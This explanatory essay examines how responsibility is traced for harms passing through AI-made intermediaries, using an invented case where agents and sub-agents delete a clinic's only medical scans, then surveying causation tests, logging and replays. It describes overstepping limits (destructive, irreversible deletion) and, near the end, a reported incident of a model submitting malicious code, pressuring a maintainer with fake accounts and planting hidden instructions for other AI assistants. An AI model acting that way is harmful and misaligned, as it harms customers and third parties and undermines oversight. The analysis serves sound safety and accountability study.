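# Attributing responsibility for harms that pass through AI-created intermediaries

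## When an AI makes the thing that does the harm

An AI system can do harm directly, as when a chatbot gives someone dangerous advice. It can also do harm indirectly, by writing a program, starting another AI system or training a model that then does the damage. The product is called an intermediary, and the system that made it is the parent system. Attributing responsibility for such harm means tracing it back through any intermediaries and deciding who, if anyone, should answer for it. Lawyers and philosophers have long had ways of doing this, since people have always acted through servants, hired hands and dangerous objects. The problem has become more pressing because AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks by running commands and changing files, now routinely make intermediaries. Companies that train agents also face the problem when they choose which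 outcomes to reward and which to penalise.

An invented example, the storage case, shows the difficulty. A company keeps records for medical practices on rented cloud servers. Its monthly bill has doubled, so one of its engineers gives an AI agent access to the storage account and a one-line instruction to cut the bill by a third. The agent finds the largest saving in a folder with an uninformative name, which holds 40 terabytes of files that nobody has opened for over a year. The files are the only copies of a clinic's old X-rays and MRI scans, which the clinic pays the company to keep. Later, a doctor at the clinic looks for a patient's earlier scan to see whether a shadow on the lung has grown, and finds the folder empty.

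The agent never deletes a scan itself. It makes something that does, and the case has four variants according to what that is.

- **(a) The buggy script.** The agent writes a short program to clear out temporary files and sets it to run every night. Where a file has no record of when anyone last opened it, the program misreads the blank as a date decades ago. The scans have no such record, and the program deletes them on its first night. Nobody, human or machine, ever chose to delete a scan.
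- **(b) The sub-agent.** The agent starts a second agent, a sub-agent, and tells it to find storage the company can do without and free it up. The sub-agent opens a few files, identifies them as medical images, reasons that nobody has needed them for a year and deletes the lot. It reports that it has freed 40 terabytes.
- **(c) The published script.** The agent's script works well for the company, and the agent posts a general version on a public code-sharing site. A stranger who looks after another clinic's computers downloads it, skips the instructions and runs it. This time the lost scans belong to a clinic that has never heard of the company.
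- **(d) The trained model.** The agent collects the engineers' past decisions about which files to keep, trains a small model to imitate them, hands over the daily clean-up and shuts down. Months of sensible decisions follow. Then the model reaches the scans, which look like nothing the engineers ever ruled on, and deletes them as clutter.

In every variant, the agent has a developer, the firm that trained it; a deployer, the firm that put it to work (here the storage company); and a user, the person who gave it the task (here the engineer).

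### How agents come to start other agents

Sub-agents are already common. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) observe in *Operational Agency* that by 2026 a single high-level instruction to a commercial developer tool could start a team of sub-agents. They give the example of an agent that writes a market report by launching a swarm of copyright-infringing scrapers.

According to the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model delegates whenever a task matches a sub-agent's description, even if the user doesn't ask. Sub-agents start in the background by default and can start their own sub-agents, down to three layers below the main conversation. Up to twenty can run at once, with no cap on how many a session can start. One type of sub-agent, called a fork, inherits the whole conversation. Other sub-agents do not receive what the user told the parent. They work from a task message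 that the parent writes and any standing instruction files, then send back a report. In the storage case, if the engineer had mentioned in passing that some folders belonged to customers, the sub-agent would have that information only if the parent passed it on. The report it sent back might contain only "freed 40 terabytes".

Under current defaults, a person does not approve each step either. Interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or in the editor VS Code now start in what Anthropic calls auto mode, where a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. It reviews a sub-agent's task before the sub-agent starts, its actions as it works (except file reads and routine edits), and its work and report at the end. The list of things it blocks by default includes "mass deletion on cloud storage", so a check that worked as intended would stop variant (b). Anthropic warns,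 though, that auto mode does not guarantee safety. The check also covers only what agents do during a session. It might stop an agent from installing a nightly deletion script, but it does not apply when a scheduler runs the script the following week, or when a stranger runs a copy.

Asking a person for permission each time may not have been much of a safeguard. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of manual permission prompts. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure does not prove carelessness, but someone who approves that many is unlikely to read the rare harmful one closely. The company also keeps an internal log of agent misbehaviour, whose past entries include the deletion of remote git branches (lines of work in a shared store of code).

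Other firms set different limits on delegation. In OpenAI's multi-agent feature for software developers, still in beta, a root agent can build a tree of sub-agents with no fixed limit on its depth or total size, though only three run at once by default. Every agent in the tree has the same tools. One of OpenAI's sample instructions tells the model to delegate proactively, and another forbids it to delegate unless the user asks. As of June 2026, OpenAI's coding agent Codex started sub-agents only on explicit request, according to the company's guide *Subagents*. Google's *Subagents* explains that Gemini CLI allows delegation by default but does not let one sub-agent call another. The open-source agent OpenClaw has a setting that tells the main agent to delegate anything more involved than a direct reply. Nesting is off by default, but sub-agents can always fall back on the main agent's login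 credentials. People at these companies chose those defaults and could have chosen others, which matters when an agent's independence seems to leave nobody to hold to account.

### Four questions inside one

Asking who is responsible for a harm can raise several questions, as a real incident shows. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break AI agents that had their own email accounts and could run commands on their own machines. One agent deleted its owner's mail server because somebody else had asked it to keep a secret. The paper lists five candidates for blame: the person who asked, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the framework's developers, who gave the agent unrestricted access to the command line, and the company that trained the model. It does not choose among them, and notes that psychologists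 study how people assign blame, philosophers how they should assign it, and lawyers how courts settle fault in practice.

For harm that passes through an intermediary, it helps to separate four questions.

*What caused the harm?* Anything that made a difference can be a cause, whether or not it has a mind. In variant (b), the causes include the sub-agent's deletion, the parent's loose instruction, the engineer's one-line task, the company's decision to grant delete rights, the developer's training of the AI system and the missing backup. One cause does not rule out another, so the AI system, developer, deployer and user can all be causes of the same loss.

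*Who deserves blame?* Fewer parties qualify here, because blame normally requires that someone knew, or should have known, what they were doing and could have done otherwise. The engineer can meet that test, as can managers and staff at the deployer and the developer. Whether an AI system ever could is disputed, and Shapira and colleagues avoid the question by using "responsibility" only for people and institutions.

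Mukherjee and Chang explain that under current law an AI system is property. It has no legal personhood, so nobody can sue it and it bears no liability of its own. Any compensation must therefore come from a developer, a deployer, a user or some other legal person, such as the stranger in variant (c). Whoever pays need not be to blame, since a company may owe a customer money for lost files even when nobody on its staff did anything wrong.

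*Which behaviour should training discourage?* Developers train agents partly by having a model attempt many tasks, scoring the results, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. Training can discourage only the behaviour of an AI system, so the answer is always the parent's vague instruction, the sub-agent's deletion, or both. The developer chooses which to discourage, since deployers and users can report what went wrong but can seldom retrain the model.

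The questions of what caused a harm, who is to blame, who must compensate the victim and what a developer should penalise can all have different answers. In the buggy script example, the script, the agent that wrote it and the engineer who started the agent all caused the loss. Blame might fall on whoever at the company decided not to keep backups, or on no one. The company probably has to compensate the clinic. A developer who studied the episode might penalise the agent for scheduling a deletion script without first testing it on a copy.

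The four questions reflect a broader division between causal and normative accounts of responsibility. A causal account traces who or what brought the harm about, using facts such as the order of events and what would have happened had one of them gone differently. A normative account determines who ought to answer for the harm, which also requires duties, roles and a view of what is fair. Two people could agree about every event in the storage case and still disagree about responsibility, because one thinks the engineer should have checked for customers' folders and the other thinks the company should never have given an agent the power to delete.

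Neither a causal nor a normative account is enough alone. Causal chains have no natural stopping point, so a purely causal account would also include whoever sold the company its cloud contract. A normative account with no causal link could hold someone responsible who had nothing to do with the loss. Most legal rules and many philosophical theories therefore require a causal connection and add a condition, such as fault or a duty, to pick out the causes that count. Questions about who is to blame and who should pay usually work this way. It is less clear whether the question of what to penalise in training does, because a developer sets a penalty to influence what the model will do next time, and may have good reason to discourage behaviour for which nobody deserves blame.

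### The responsibility gap

Sometimes no one can be found to blame for a harm. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that machines that learn would make this increasingly common.

Matthias argues that we can justly hold a person responsible only if she had control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual describes what the machine will do, which passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. The operator is then responsible for harm the machine does while running as specified, and the manufacturer for harm caused by a flaw. This rule breaks down for a learning machine, because it changes its own behaviour after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour,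 so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, since the lift had altered its own settings in use. Such errors are not simply defects either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. The result is a responsibility gap, in which nobody had enough control to be justly blamed.

Variant (d) fits this description closely. The small model learned its behavior from examples, and neither the engineer nor the developer of the parent agent saw how it would treat a scan. Variant (a) raises a different problem. The script has an ordinary flaw, so its manufacturer is responsible under Matthias's traditional rule, but that manufacturer is an AI agent.

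However, the argument moves too quickly from "nobody could predict this particular act" to "nobody had control". Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without properly warning of the dangers. People can foresee a kind of accident without foreseeing when it will happen or which folder it will affect. Mass deletion of cloud storage, for example, is familiar enough that Anthropic put it on a list of things to block.

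Others deny that there is a gap. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that harm done by AI leaves too many responsible people rather than too few. By responsibility he means answerability, which is owing others an account of what one did and why. On his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and already had an obligation to guard against harm of that type, even if she was not at fault. His model is a lorry driver who does nothing wrong but, through bad luck, runs over and kills a child. It would be callous of the driver to treat the death as nothing to do with him, and the child's parents have a right to hear from him. He can escape blame by showing that he took due care, whereas under strict liability he would be legally liable regardless of fault. If an autonomous lorry replaces the driver, Kiener thinks many people become answerable in the way the driver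 was, including the engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users.

The more common view among philosophers is that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, which would exclude the driver's unavoidable accident. Kiener offers his account as the best explanation of such cases and says it is not conclusive. Even if he is right, much of Matthias's worry remains, because several people may owe the clinic an explanation while none of them deserves blame. Kiener's condition also requires that a person caused the harm. In variant (c), where a stranger ran a script that an agent had written for someone else, it is not obvious that the people who trained the agent caused the loss.

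## Testing whether the first system's act caused the harm

On Kiener's account and under most legal rules, nobody answers for a harm they did not help to cause. Courts in English-speaking countries test for causation in two stages. A *factual cause* is an act that made a difference to whether the harm happened, by some stated test. *Proximate cause* is the legal limit on which factual causes can carry liability, including rules about later actors and foreseeable dangers. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have all had trouble stating a test for factual cause that works. The hard cases mostly involve spare causes, which an agent routinely produces when it can start several sub-agents on one job.

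### The but-for test

The but-for test is by far the most common test of factual cause, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*. Under this test, the defendant's act was a cause if the victim would not have come to harm without it. In the buggy script variant of the storage case, the scans would still have been in their folder the next morning if the agent had not written the script, so writing it was a cause of the loss.

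The result of the test depends on exactly what one imagines away. *Causation in the Law*, an essay on the legal philosopher John Gardner's website, points out that in many legal systems an injured road user must show that a motorist's negligence caused the injury, not merely that the motorist drove negligently and hit him. The same distinction matters in the sub-agent variant. If the parent had started no sub-agent, the scans would have survived. If the parent had started it with a clearer instruction, the scans might still have been lost, because the sub-agent might have ignored the instruction. So starting the sub-agent can pass the test while the vague wording, the part anyone would criticise, fails it.

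The test goes wrong when the harm could have come about in more than one way. Suppose two hunters independently shoot a third through the heart at the same moment. Neither shot was necessary, given the other, so neither passes the test, which leaves the death without a cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In pre-emption, a backup is ready but never acts. Suppose a trainee assassin shoots the victim while a supervisor waits to fire if the trainee loses his nerve. The trainee plainly killed the victim, but his shot fails the test because the victim would have died without it.

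Courts do not accept these results of the but-for test. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that when two culpable people each do enough to cause the harm, courts hold both liable. In cases of pre-emption, where one person's act causes the harm before the other's can, courts hold only the first person liable.

### One parent and two sub-agents

Suppose the parent agent starts two sub-agents. It tells the first to clear the folder, and the second to check afterwards and clear it if the first has not. The first sub-agent deletes the scans, and the second finds nothing left to do. A structural causal model, a set of variables with equations that define each variable's value in terms of others, represents this case in four lines. Each variable is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not.

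- P = 1. The parent starts both sub-agents.
- S = P. The first sub-agent deletes the scans if the parent starts it.
- B = P and not S. The second deletes them if the parent starts it and the first has not done the job.
- H = S or B. The clinic loses the scans if either sub-agent deletes them.

The equals sign assigns the value on the right to the variable on the left, as in a computer program. To find out what would have happened if a variable had had a different value, one overrides it with that value and recomputes every variable that depends on it.

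In the actual case, P = 1, so S = 1, B = 0 and H = 1. If we set S to 0 and leave P at 1, B becomes 1 and H is still 1, so the first sub-agent, which deleted the scans, fails the but-for test. If we instead set P to 0, then S, B and H all become 0, so the parent passes. By this test, the parent caused the loss but the sub-agent that carried out its orders did not. If another firm had supplied that sub-agent, the firm could truthfully say that its product made no difference.

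The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a different test for such cases, called NESS, under which a cause is a *necessary element of a sufficient set*. This means that some set of conditions that actually held was enough to produce the harm, but would not have been enough without the cause. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, expressed the test in structural equations. Here S = 1 alone is enough for H = 1. Without it the set is empty and no longer sufficient, so S = 1 is a cause. The second sub-agent would have stepped in, but that doesn't matter because it is not in the set. The parent's act was likewise enough for S = 1, and NESS lets causes link into chains, so the parent's act is also a cause of the harm.

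For conditions to be "enough" for a result, Wright requires *causal* sufficiency, which means they must bring it about under a causal law that runs in one direction. Deduction can also run from effect to cause. Given that the scans are gone and the second sub-agent did nothing, we can deduce that the first deleted them, but the missing scans did not cause it to do so. Beckers argues that structural equations already run in one direction, although Wright is sceptical of them.

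The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed the most influential definition built on such equations. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015), Halpern simplified it to three conditions.

1. The proposed cause and the harm both happened.
2. There is some set of other variables, possibly empty, such that if one freezes them at the values they actually had and changes the proposed cause, the harm does not happen.
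3. The cause contains nothing superfluous, meaning that no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

The second condition is the main test. In the storage model, if we freeze B at its actual value, 0, and override S with 0, neither sub-agent deletes anything and H is 0, so the first sub-agent counts as a cause. The parent counts as a cause even if we freeze nothing. The third condition stops "deleting the scans and sending a status report" from counting as a cause when the deletion alone would be enough.

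Halpern defends freezing B even though the second sub-agent *would* have acted. He argues that when people explain why the first in line was the cause, they point to what actually happened, and here the second sub-agent deleted nothing. Earlier versions of the definition allowed other variables to be set to values they never had, which made some strange things count as causes. The modified version allows only actual values. It also correctly excludes the second sub-agent's readiness as a cause, because the first sub-agent had already deleted the scans and no choice of frozen variables makes that readiness matter.

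The answers change if the second sub-agent does not wait and both delete the scans at the same moment, so that B = P. B is now 1, so freezing it at its actual value leaves the scans lost whatever the first sub-agent does. Under the modified definition, the two deletions together are the cause, and each is only part of it.

| Event | But-for | NESS | Modified Halpern-Pearl |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Second sub-agent waits* | | | |
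| Parent starts both | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| First deletes the scans | Not a cause | Cause | Cause |
| Second stands ready | Not a cause | Not a cause | Not a cause |
| *Both delete at once* | | | |
| Parent starts both | Cause | Cause | Cause |
| First deletes the scans | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a cause |
| Second deletes the scans | Not a cause | Cause | Part of a cause |

The parent passes every test in the table, but only because both sub-agents depend on it. Suppose the company also had an old clean-up rule that would have erased the folder a week later. The scans would then have been lost even without the parent, so it too would fail the but-for test. It would still be a cause under NESS, and also under Halpern's definition if the old rule is held fixed at "did not run".

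*The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility* (Wright, 2003) separates causation from a limit on liability, under which a defendant who caused a harm still owes nothing if it would have happened anyway without anyone's wrongdoing. One of the puzzles behind the article is the case of a person who is electrocuted by unmarked high-voltage wires a second before a fall would have killed them. If the old clean-up rule was nobody's fault, this limit could protect the storage company, although courts often require the defendant to prove that the harm would have happened anyway without wrongdoing.

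The model also assumes that each sub-agent's behaviour follows with certainty from its instructions. The vast majority of work on actual causation shares this assumption, according to *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024). But language models' output is usually partly random, so the same instruction can lead to different acts. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) offers one way to drop the assumption, by letting an equation allow several outcomes. A harm then depends on an act if, without the act, the harm *might* not have happened. So if the second sub-agent would probably, but not certainly, have deleted the scans if the first had not acted, the first passes even a but-for test. This version of the test is very easy to pass, because even a one-in-a-million chance that the second sub-agent would have held back is enough.

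### Removed backups and missing checks

A parent can also contribute to a loss without making anything that touches the files. Suppose it turns off the nightly backup to save money, and a week later an unrelated program deletes the scans. With the backup on, the company would have restored them the next morning. This is double prevention, in which someone stops something that would have stopped the harm. The usual example is a person who keeps a lifeguard from reaching a drowning swimmer. An omission is a simpler case, such as when nobody at the company sets up a backup.

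Both pass the but-for test, but philosophers disagree about whether either is a cause. In *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013), Halpern and Hitchcock sort the views on omissions using the example of a neighbour who fails to water someone's flowers during a hot spell. Helen Beebee and Michael Moore hold that the heat killed the flowers and the neighbour's inaction caused nothing. David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer count the inaction as a genuine cause. Phil Dowe and Ned Hall give it a secondary status, and Sarah McGrath holds that its status depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers.

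The best argument for not counting omissions as causes is that there are far too many of them. In an example from *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008), a hospital has 100 doctors, and the one assigned to a patient forgets to treat him, though any of the other 99 could have. If failing to treat him is a cause of his staying ill, there seem to be 100 such causes. The same goes for everyone who could have copied the clinic's scans and did not.

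However, it is hard to say what counts as an omission. Halpern and Hitchcock ask whether holding one's breath is an act or just an absence of breathing. The distinction between acts and omissions is even less clear with software, since an agent can end a backup by changing a setting or by letting a subscription lapse, and the files are equally exposed. It would be strange if the causes of the loss depended on which of these the cloud provider's design required.

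According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the law usually imposes no liability for failing to prevent a harm, except on people who have a special status, have undertaken to help or have created the danger. The storage company had undertaken to keep the scans, so its missing backup could count against it, while a passing engineer's failure to make a copy would not. Courts often treat double prevention as causing the harm, but sometimes treat it like an omission.

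Suppose the parent turns off the backup on the same day that the company's payment for it runs out, so that either event alone would have left the scans unprotected. NESS counts both events as causes, just as it would if two sub-agents deleted the scans at once. Courts hold both parties liable for two sufficient acts, but mostly hold neither liable for two sufficient omissions or double preventions. That makes sense if omissions and double preventions matter in law only when the harm would not have happened without them, whereas an act can matter just because it produced the harm.

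Approval steps raise the same issue. If the parent switched off a prompt that would have asked the engineer to confirm the deletion, that caused the loss only if the engineer would have said no. Users approve the great majority of such prompts, so settling this requires evidence of what this engineer would have done.

### Chains that do not carry the cause through

Causation is not always transitive. The parent's act can cause the sub-agent's act, and the sub-agent's act can cause the harm, without the parent's act causing the harm. Transitivity seems obvious, though, and Lewis insisted on it, partly to deal with pre-emption.

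Suppose the clinic's storage plan is about to expire, and the provider will wipe the account that night unless someone renews it. The agent renews by moving everything to a cheaper plan. The cheaper plan comes with a clean-up program that deletes files nobody has opened for a year, and the scans are gone by morning. Let R stand for the renewal, C for the clean-up and H for the loss:

- C = R. The clean-up runs if the agent renews.
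- H = C or not R. The scans go if the clean-up runs or if nobody renews.

The renewal caused the clean-up, because the program would not have run without it. The clean-up caused the loss, because the scans would have survived if the plan had been renewed and the clean-up had not run. Yet the renewal made no difference to whether the scans survived, because the provider would have wiped them if the agent had done nothing.

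The tests give different results for this case. NESS causation is transitive, so the renewal counts as a cause. It does not count under Halpern's definition, because the scans are lost with or without the renewal, whether or not the clean-up is held fixed at "ran". Beckers, whose 2020 paper uses equations of this form to show how NESS differs from counterfactual tests, proposes a compromise. It keeps the NESS chain but adds the condition that the act's absence would not have produced the harm by the same route or by part of it. Under that definition, the first of the two sub-agents is still a cause, because without it the loss would have come through the second, but the renewal is not a cause.

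In practice the difference may be smaller than it looks. A court that followed Wright could call the renewal a cause but still excuse whoever answers for the agent, because the clinic would have lost the scans anyway. The difference matters more for a developer, since penalizing every act in the chain would also discourage renewing a plan that was about to lapse.

Whether an act counts as a cause can also depend on which variables the model uses. Halpern discusses an engineer who switches a train from the left track to the right, where both tracks lead to the same station. Flipping the switch does not cause the arrival if the model has a single variable for which track the train takes, but it does if the model has one variable for each track. In the second model, one can hold fixed that the train is not on the left track, and then it never arrives without the flip. The same applies to a parent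 agent that sends a deletion job to one of two identical sub-agents. Whether its choice between them caused the loss depends on whether the model has one variable or two. Halpern says he knows no convincing way to show that a definition of causation is the right one, and hopes only to show that his is useful.

### Why the chip maker passes

All of these refinements widen what counts as a cause. Halpern proves that anything that passes the but-for test is also a cause under every version of his and Pearl's definition, and Beckers proves the same for NESS. So the maker of the chips the agent runs on is a cause of the loss on every test, because without the chips there would have been no agent and no deletion. The company that sold the clinic its scanner also counts as a cause on every test.

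Even more things may count as causes under NESS. *Causation in the Law* gives the example of someone who sells a killer the gun used in the killing, although the killer already had access to another. The sale made no difference to whether the victim died, but the gun that fired the shot belongs to a set of conditions sufficient for the death. A public code library that a sub-agent used would count as a cause in the same way, even if the sub-agent could easily have written the code itself.

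Causing a harm is clearly not enough to make someone responsible for it. Byrne (2021), in *MAKING Ethics*, describes a man who poisons another person's gin. The victim notices, goes out to buy a new bottle and is killed by a car on the way. The poisoner caused the death, but nobody should convict him of killing.

Byrne's solution is to ask who *did* the harm instead of who caused it. If Annie tells Ben to break a window and he does, she causes it to break, but Ben breaks it. If she sabotages the lintel over Ben's front door and it falls and breaks his leg, she breaks his leg herself. On this view, the parent agent in the sub-agent variant caused the scans to be lost but did not delete them. In the script variant, the program works like a trap, so the parent agent presumably did delete them.

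This fits how people talk, and it immediately rules out the chip maker. It is less helpful with the trained model, because people would disagree about whether the parent deleted the scans by means of that model or only made something that went on to delete them, and ordinary verbs do not settle the question. The law also does not excuse someone who merely gives orders, since a person who pays for a killing is an accomplice to it.

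### Ranking causes by how abnormal they are

When people explain why a house burned down, they mention the match and leave out the oxygen, although the fire needed both. Several philosophers think this is just a habit of conversation. Lewis called it "invidious discrimination" and said he had nothing to say about it. Halpern and Hitchcock think it belongs in the account of causation itself and propose a way to include it.

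They start from an earlier version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. To show that something was a cause, one describes a witness, which is an imagined situation where that thing is absent and the harm does not happen. They then rank situations by how normal they are and use the ranking to change the definition in two ways. A witness counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. Among the causes that remain, one is better than another if its most normal witness is more normal.

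The witness for the match is a room with air and no lit match, which is ordinary. The witness for the oxygen is a lit match in a room with no air, which is so odd that the oxygen does not count as a cause. In a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen, the ranking changes and the oxygen can count as a cause. The chip maker does not count as a cause in the storage case for the same reason, since a world where nobody sells computer chips is much stranger than one where an agent deletes some files. It would be normal for an agent to check who owns a folder before emptying it, so the parent's failure to check ranks high as a cause.

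The ranking also explains why causes seem to fade along a chain. In Halpern and Hitchcock's example, a lit match sets fire to a cask of rum, the ship burns, the insurer loses a fortune and a ruined executive kills himself. The match led to the suicide only because of several unusual circumstances, including the rum and the executive's state of mind. The insurer's loss depended on fewer such circumstances to lead to the suicide, so it is the better cause. The link between an act and a harm weakens with the number of unusual conditions it depends on, so a long chain of sub-agents doing routine work need not weaken it at all.

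Another argument for using normality is that some very different cases have the same equations, apart from the names of the variables. Suppose one sub-agent copies the scans to a new folder, and a second deletes the originals only because it sees the copy. Most people would say the copying did not save the scans, since it created the only danger it protected them from. But the equations match those for the sub-agent with a backup. If freezing the second sub-agent's behaviour shows that the first deletion caused the loss in that case, freezing it here shows that the copying caused the scans to survive. Halpern and Hitchcock separate the cases by saying that a second sub-agent that deletes originals when there is no copy would be behaving less normally than the real one.

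This works, but the result depends heavily on the ranking. In the example where a second sub-agent waits in case the first fails, the first deletion counts as a cause only if a situation where neither sub-agent deletes the scans is normal enough. That is reasonable if "normal" means what ought to happen to a clinic's records, but less reasonable if it means what the software does, because a sub-agent with orders to finish the job typically would. Under the second meaning, Halpern and Hitchcock's own guidelines could imply that the first deletion was not a cause.

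They accept that "normal" can mean what usually happens, what morality or the law requires, what a company's policy permits, or how a machine should work. The obvious objection is that causation is meant to be a fact about the world, but this approach makes it depend on values, context and who is judging. A disagreement about what agents should do could then become a disagreement about what caused the loss.

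Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the objective part is the equations, which one could in principle check by changing one thing and watching the result. Saying that one event caused another is a more specialised judgement, which people make afterwards, often to hold someone responsible. They cite Christopher Hitchcock and Joshua Knobe's argument that these judgements help people pick out what to correct, which would make it legitimate for norms to influence them. Someone who wants to avoid losing more scans should change how the agent handles unfamiliar folders, and knowing that the agent runs on chips doesn't help with that. Knobe's experiments also suggest that people judge causes partly by whether someone broke a rule.

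It is a good defence of why people talk as they do, but it has two problems for anyone trying to settle responsibility. The first is that the reasoning can become circular. Halpern and Hitchcock note that people must be able to apply the norm before they know what caused the harm. "Test a deletion script on a copy first" meets this requirement, but "Do not cause data loss" does not, because one cannot tell whether an agent broke that rule without knowing what caused the loss.

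The second problem is that if normal means usual, an agent that often deletes the wrong files is behaving normally when it does so again, and so becomes less of a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock consider a neighbour known for forgetting to water flowers. They suspect that people would blame the neighbour just as much but shift some of the causal responsibility to the homeowner who chose that neighbour. It may be fair to shift some to the storage company, which gave an agent the power to delete files. But it would be odd if a developer could make its product less of a cause of harm by making it consistently careless.

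Beckers argues in the 2025 paper that causal judgements are for learning and communicating how a system works, rather than for picking targets for correction. On that account, the first sub-agent counts as a cause without any appeal to norms, because the backup is the part of the model we might be wrong about, and if we ignore it, the scans might have survived if the first sub-agent had not acted.

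Keeping norms out of the causal test also has a practical advantage. If the clinic and the storage company use a test without norms, such as NESS, they can agree on the equations and then argue openly about who should have checked the folder. If the test includes norms, that argument becomes part of the dispute about what caused the loss, and it is harder to tell which disagreements more evidence could settle.

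## Establishing what happened from logs and replays

The causal tests all start from agreed facts about who did what, but after a real loss somebody has to establish those facts. Suppose the clinic complains and the storage company opens its cloud provider's audit log. In the sub-agent variant, the log may show only that an account deleted 40 terabytes at two in the morning. The company still needs to know which agent was using the account, who had instructed it and in what words, who had given it the power to delete, and which firm had built the model. The log may not even include the deletion. Amazon's audit log, CloudTrail, for example, leaves out deletions of individual files unless the customer turns that feature on.

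### Tying an act to its origin

Shared credentials cause much of the difficulty in telling which agent acted. If a sub-agent uses its parent's login, as OpenClaw allows, the cloud provider sees the same account whichever of them acts. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a single session, its own identifier and letting outsiders look up information about it. An identifier for the model alone would not help much, because the parent and the sub-agent may well run on the same model.

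An identifier does not show who an agent was acting for. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes recording this by extending the protocols that let people log in to one website through another. The user issues a delegation token, a signed digital document that identifies the user and the agent and sets out what the agent may do. The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020) can record a longer chain of delegation by nesting each earlier actor inside the entry for the next, so a sub-agent's request could carry the identities of both the parent and the engineer. However, the standard includes earlier actors for information only, and services must ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request. The chain would therefore help an investigator afterwards, but it would not stop a deletion that the parent had no right to order.

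Tokens record what an agent was authorized to do, but not what the agents told each other. The engineer's permission to manage storage looks the same whether the parent agent wrote "free up what we can do without" or "ask the customer first". A useful hand-off log would also keep the parent's message, the context the parent had when writing it, the report that came back, and the version of each model. Such logs would contain a lot of customer data, which is a reason not to keep them forever. The EU's AI Act requires built-in automatic event logging only for high-risk systems, and an agent that manages storage is unlikely to be one.

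Scripts and trained models are harder to trace than sub-agents. The nightly script runs under the scheduler's account long after the agent's session has ended, so only a note in the file or its version history connects it to the agent. A stranger who downloads the published script can delete the note. For the trained model, the investigator would also need the training examples, because they shaped its behavior as an instruction shapes a sub-agent's.

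Investigators can also miss a well-recorded incident if they don't search the right records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had broken into real systems during tests. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, this time including sub-agent logs, and found no other incidents as serious.

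### Rerunning the chain with one thing changed

A log gives the order of events, but a but-for test also requires evidence of what would have happened otherwise. An investigator can look for that evidence by running a replay. The investigator restores the parent's context and a copy of the storage account as they stood just before the hand-off, adds "check who owns each folder first" to the parent's message, and reruns the chain. This is the same operation as overriding a variable in a structural causal model, except that the investigator runs the real agents instead of computing the result from equations. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explicitly models a run as a structural causal model, resamples one step, and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts.

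One rerun establishes very little, because a model can respond differently to the same instruction. The investigator needs many runs with the new wording and many with the old. The runs with the old wording are needed because restoring the agent may itself change what it does. According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), *ReplayRCA* (2026) handles this by comparing each changed action with a placebo, a replay of the original action. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out that later steps in a long rerun can also diverge for reasons unrelated to the change, so its method edits what the agent has in view at a single decision point.

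The result is a difference in rates, which may not show whether the wording caused a particular loss. Suppose the scans disappear in 60 of 100 runs with the vague instruction and in 45 of 100 with the clearer one. The clearer wording evidently helps, but it might not have saved the scans on the day. Of the 60 losses, it might have prevented as few as 15, if it never caused a deletion that the vague wording would have avoided, or as many as 55, if 40 of its 45 deletions came in runs that would have gone well with the vague wording. So the chance that the vague wording made the difference on the day is between 25% and 92%. Running more replays would make the two rates more precise but would not close that gap. Tian and Pearl (2000) derived the general limits in *Probabilities of Causation*.

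The upper end is implausible here, since telling an agent to check who owns a folder should seldom cause it to delete one. If we assume that it never does, there is a 25% chance that the vague wording made a difference, so it probably didn't. On the same assumption, the vague wording is more likely than not to have made a difference only if it more than doubles the rate of loss.

Reusing the random numbers from the original run does not reliably avoid these problems. Hosted models' outputs can vary even at settings meant to remove randomness, as *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil et al., 2024) reports. Even if the randomness could be controlled perfectly, a new instruction changes the probability of every word that follows, so it is unclear what it would mean for the model to make "the same" random choice.

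### Replays of a real attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has used replays to investigate an incident of its own. In July 2026 it was testing whether AI models could break into a simulated network, with internet access left on. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had targeted a real open-source project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, though no real-world harm resulted, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The model also planted hidden instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned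 actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs.

During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". It may have attacked because it thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by changing what the model knew.

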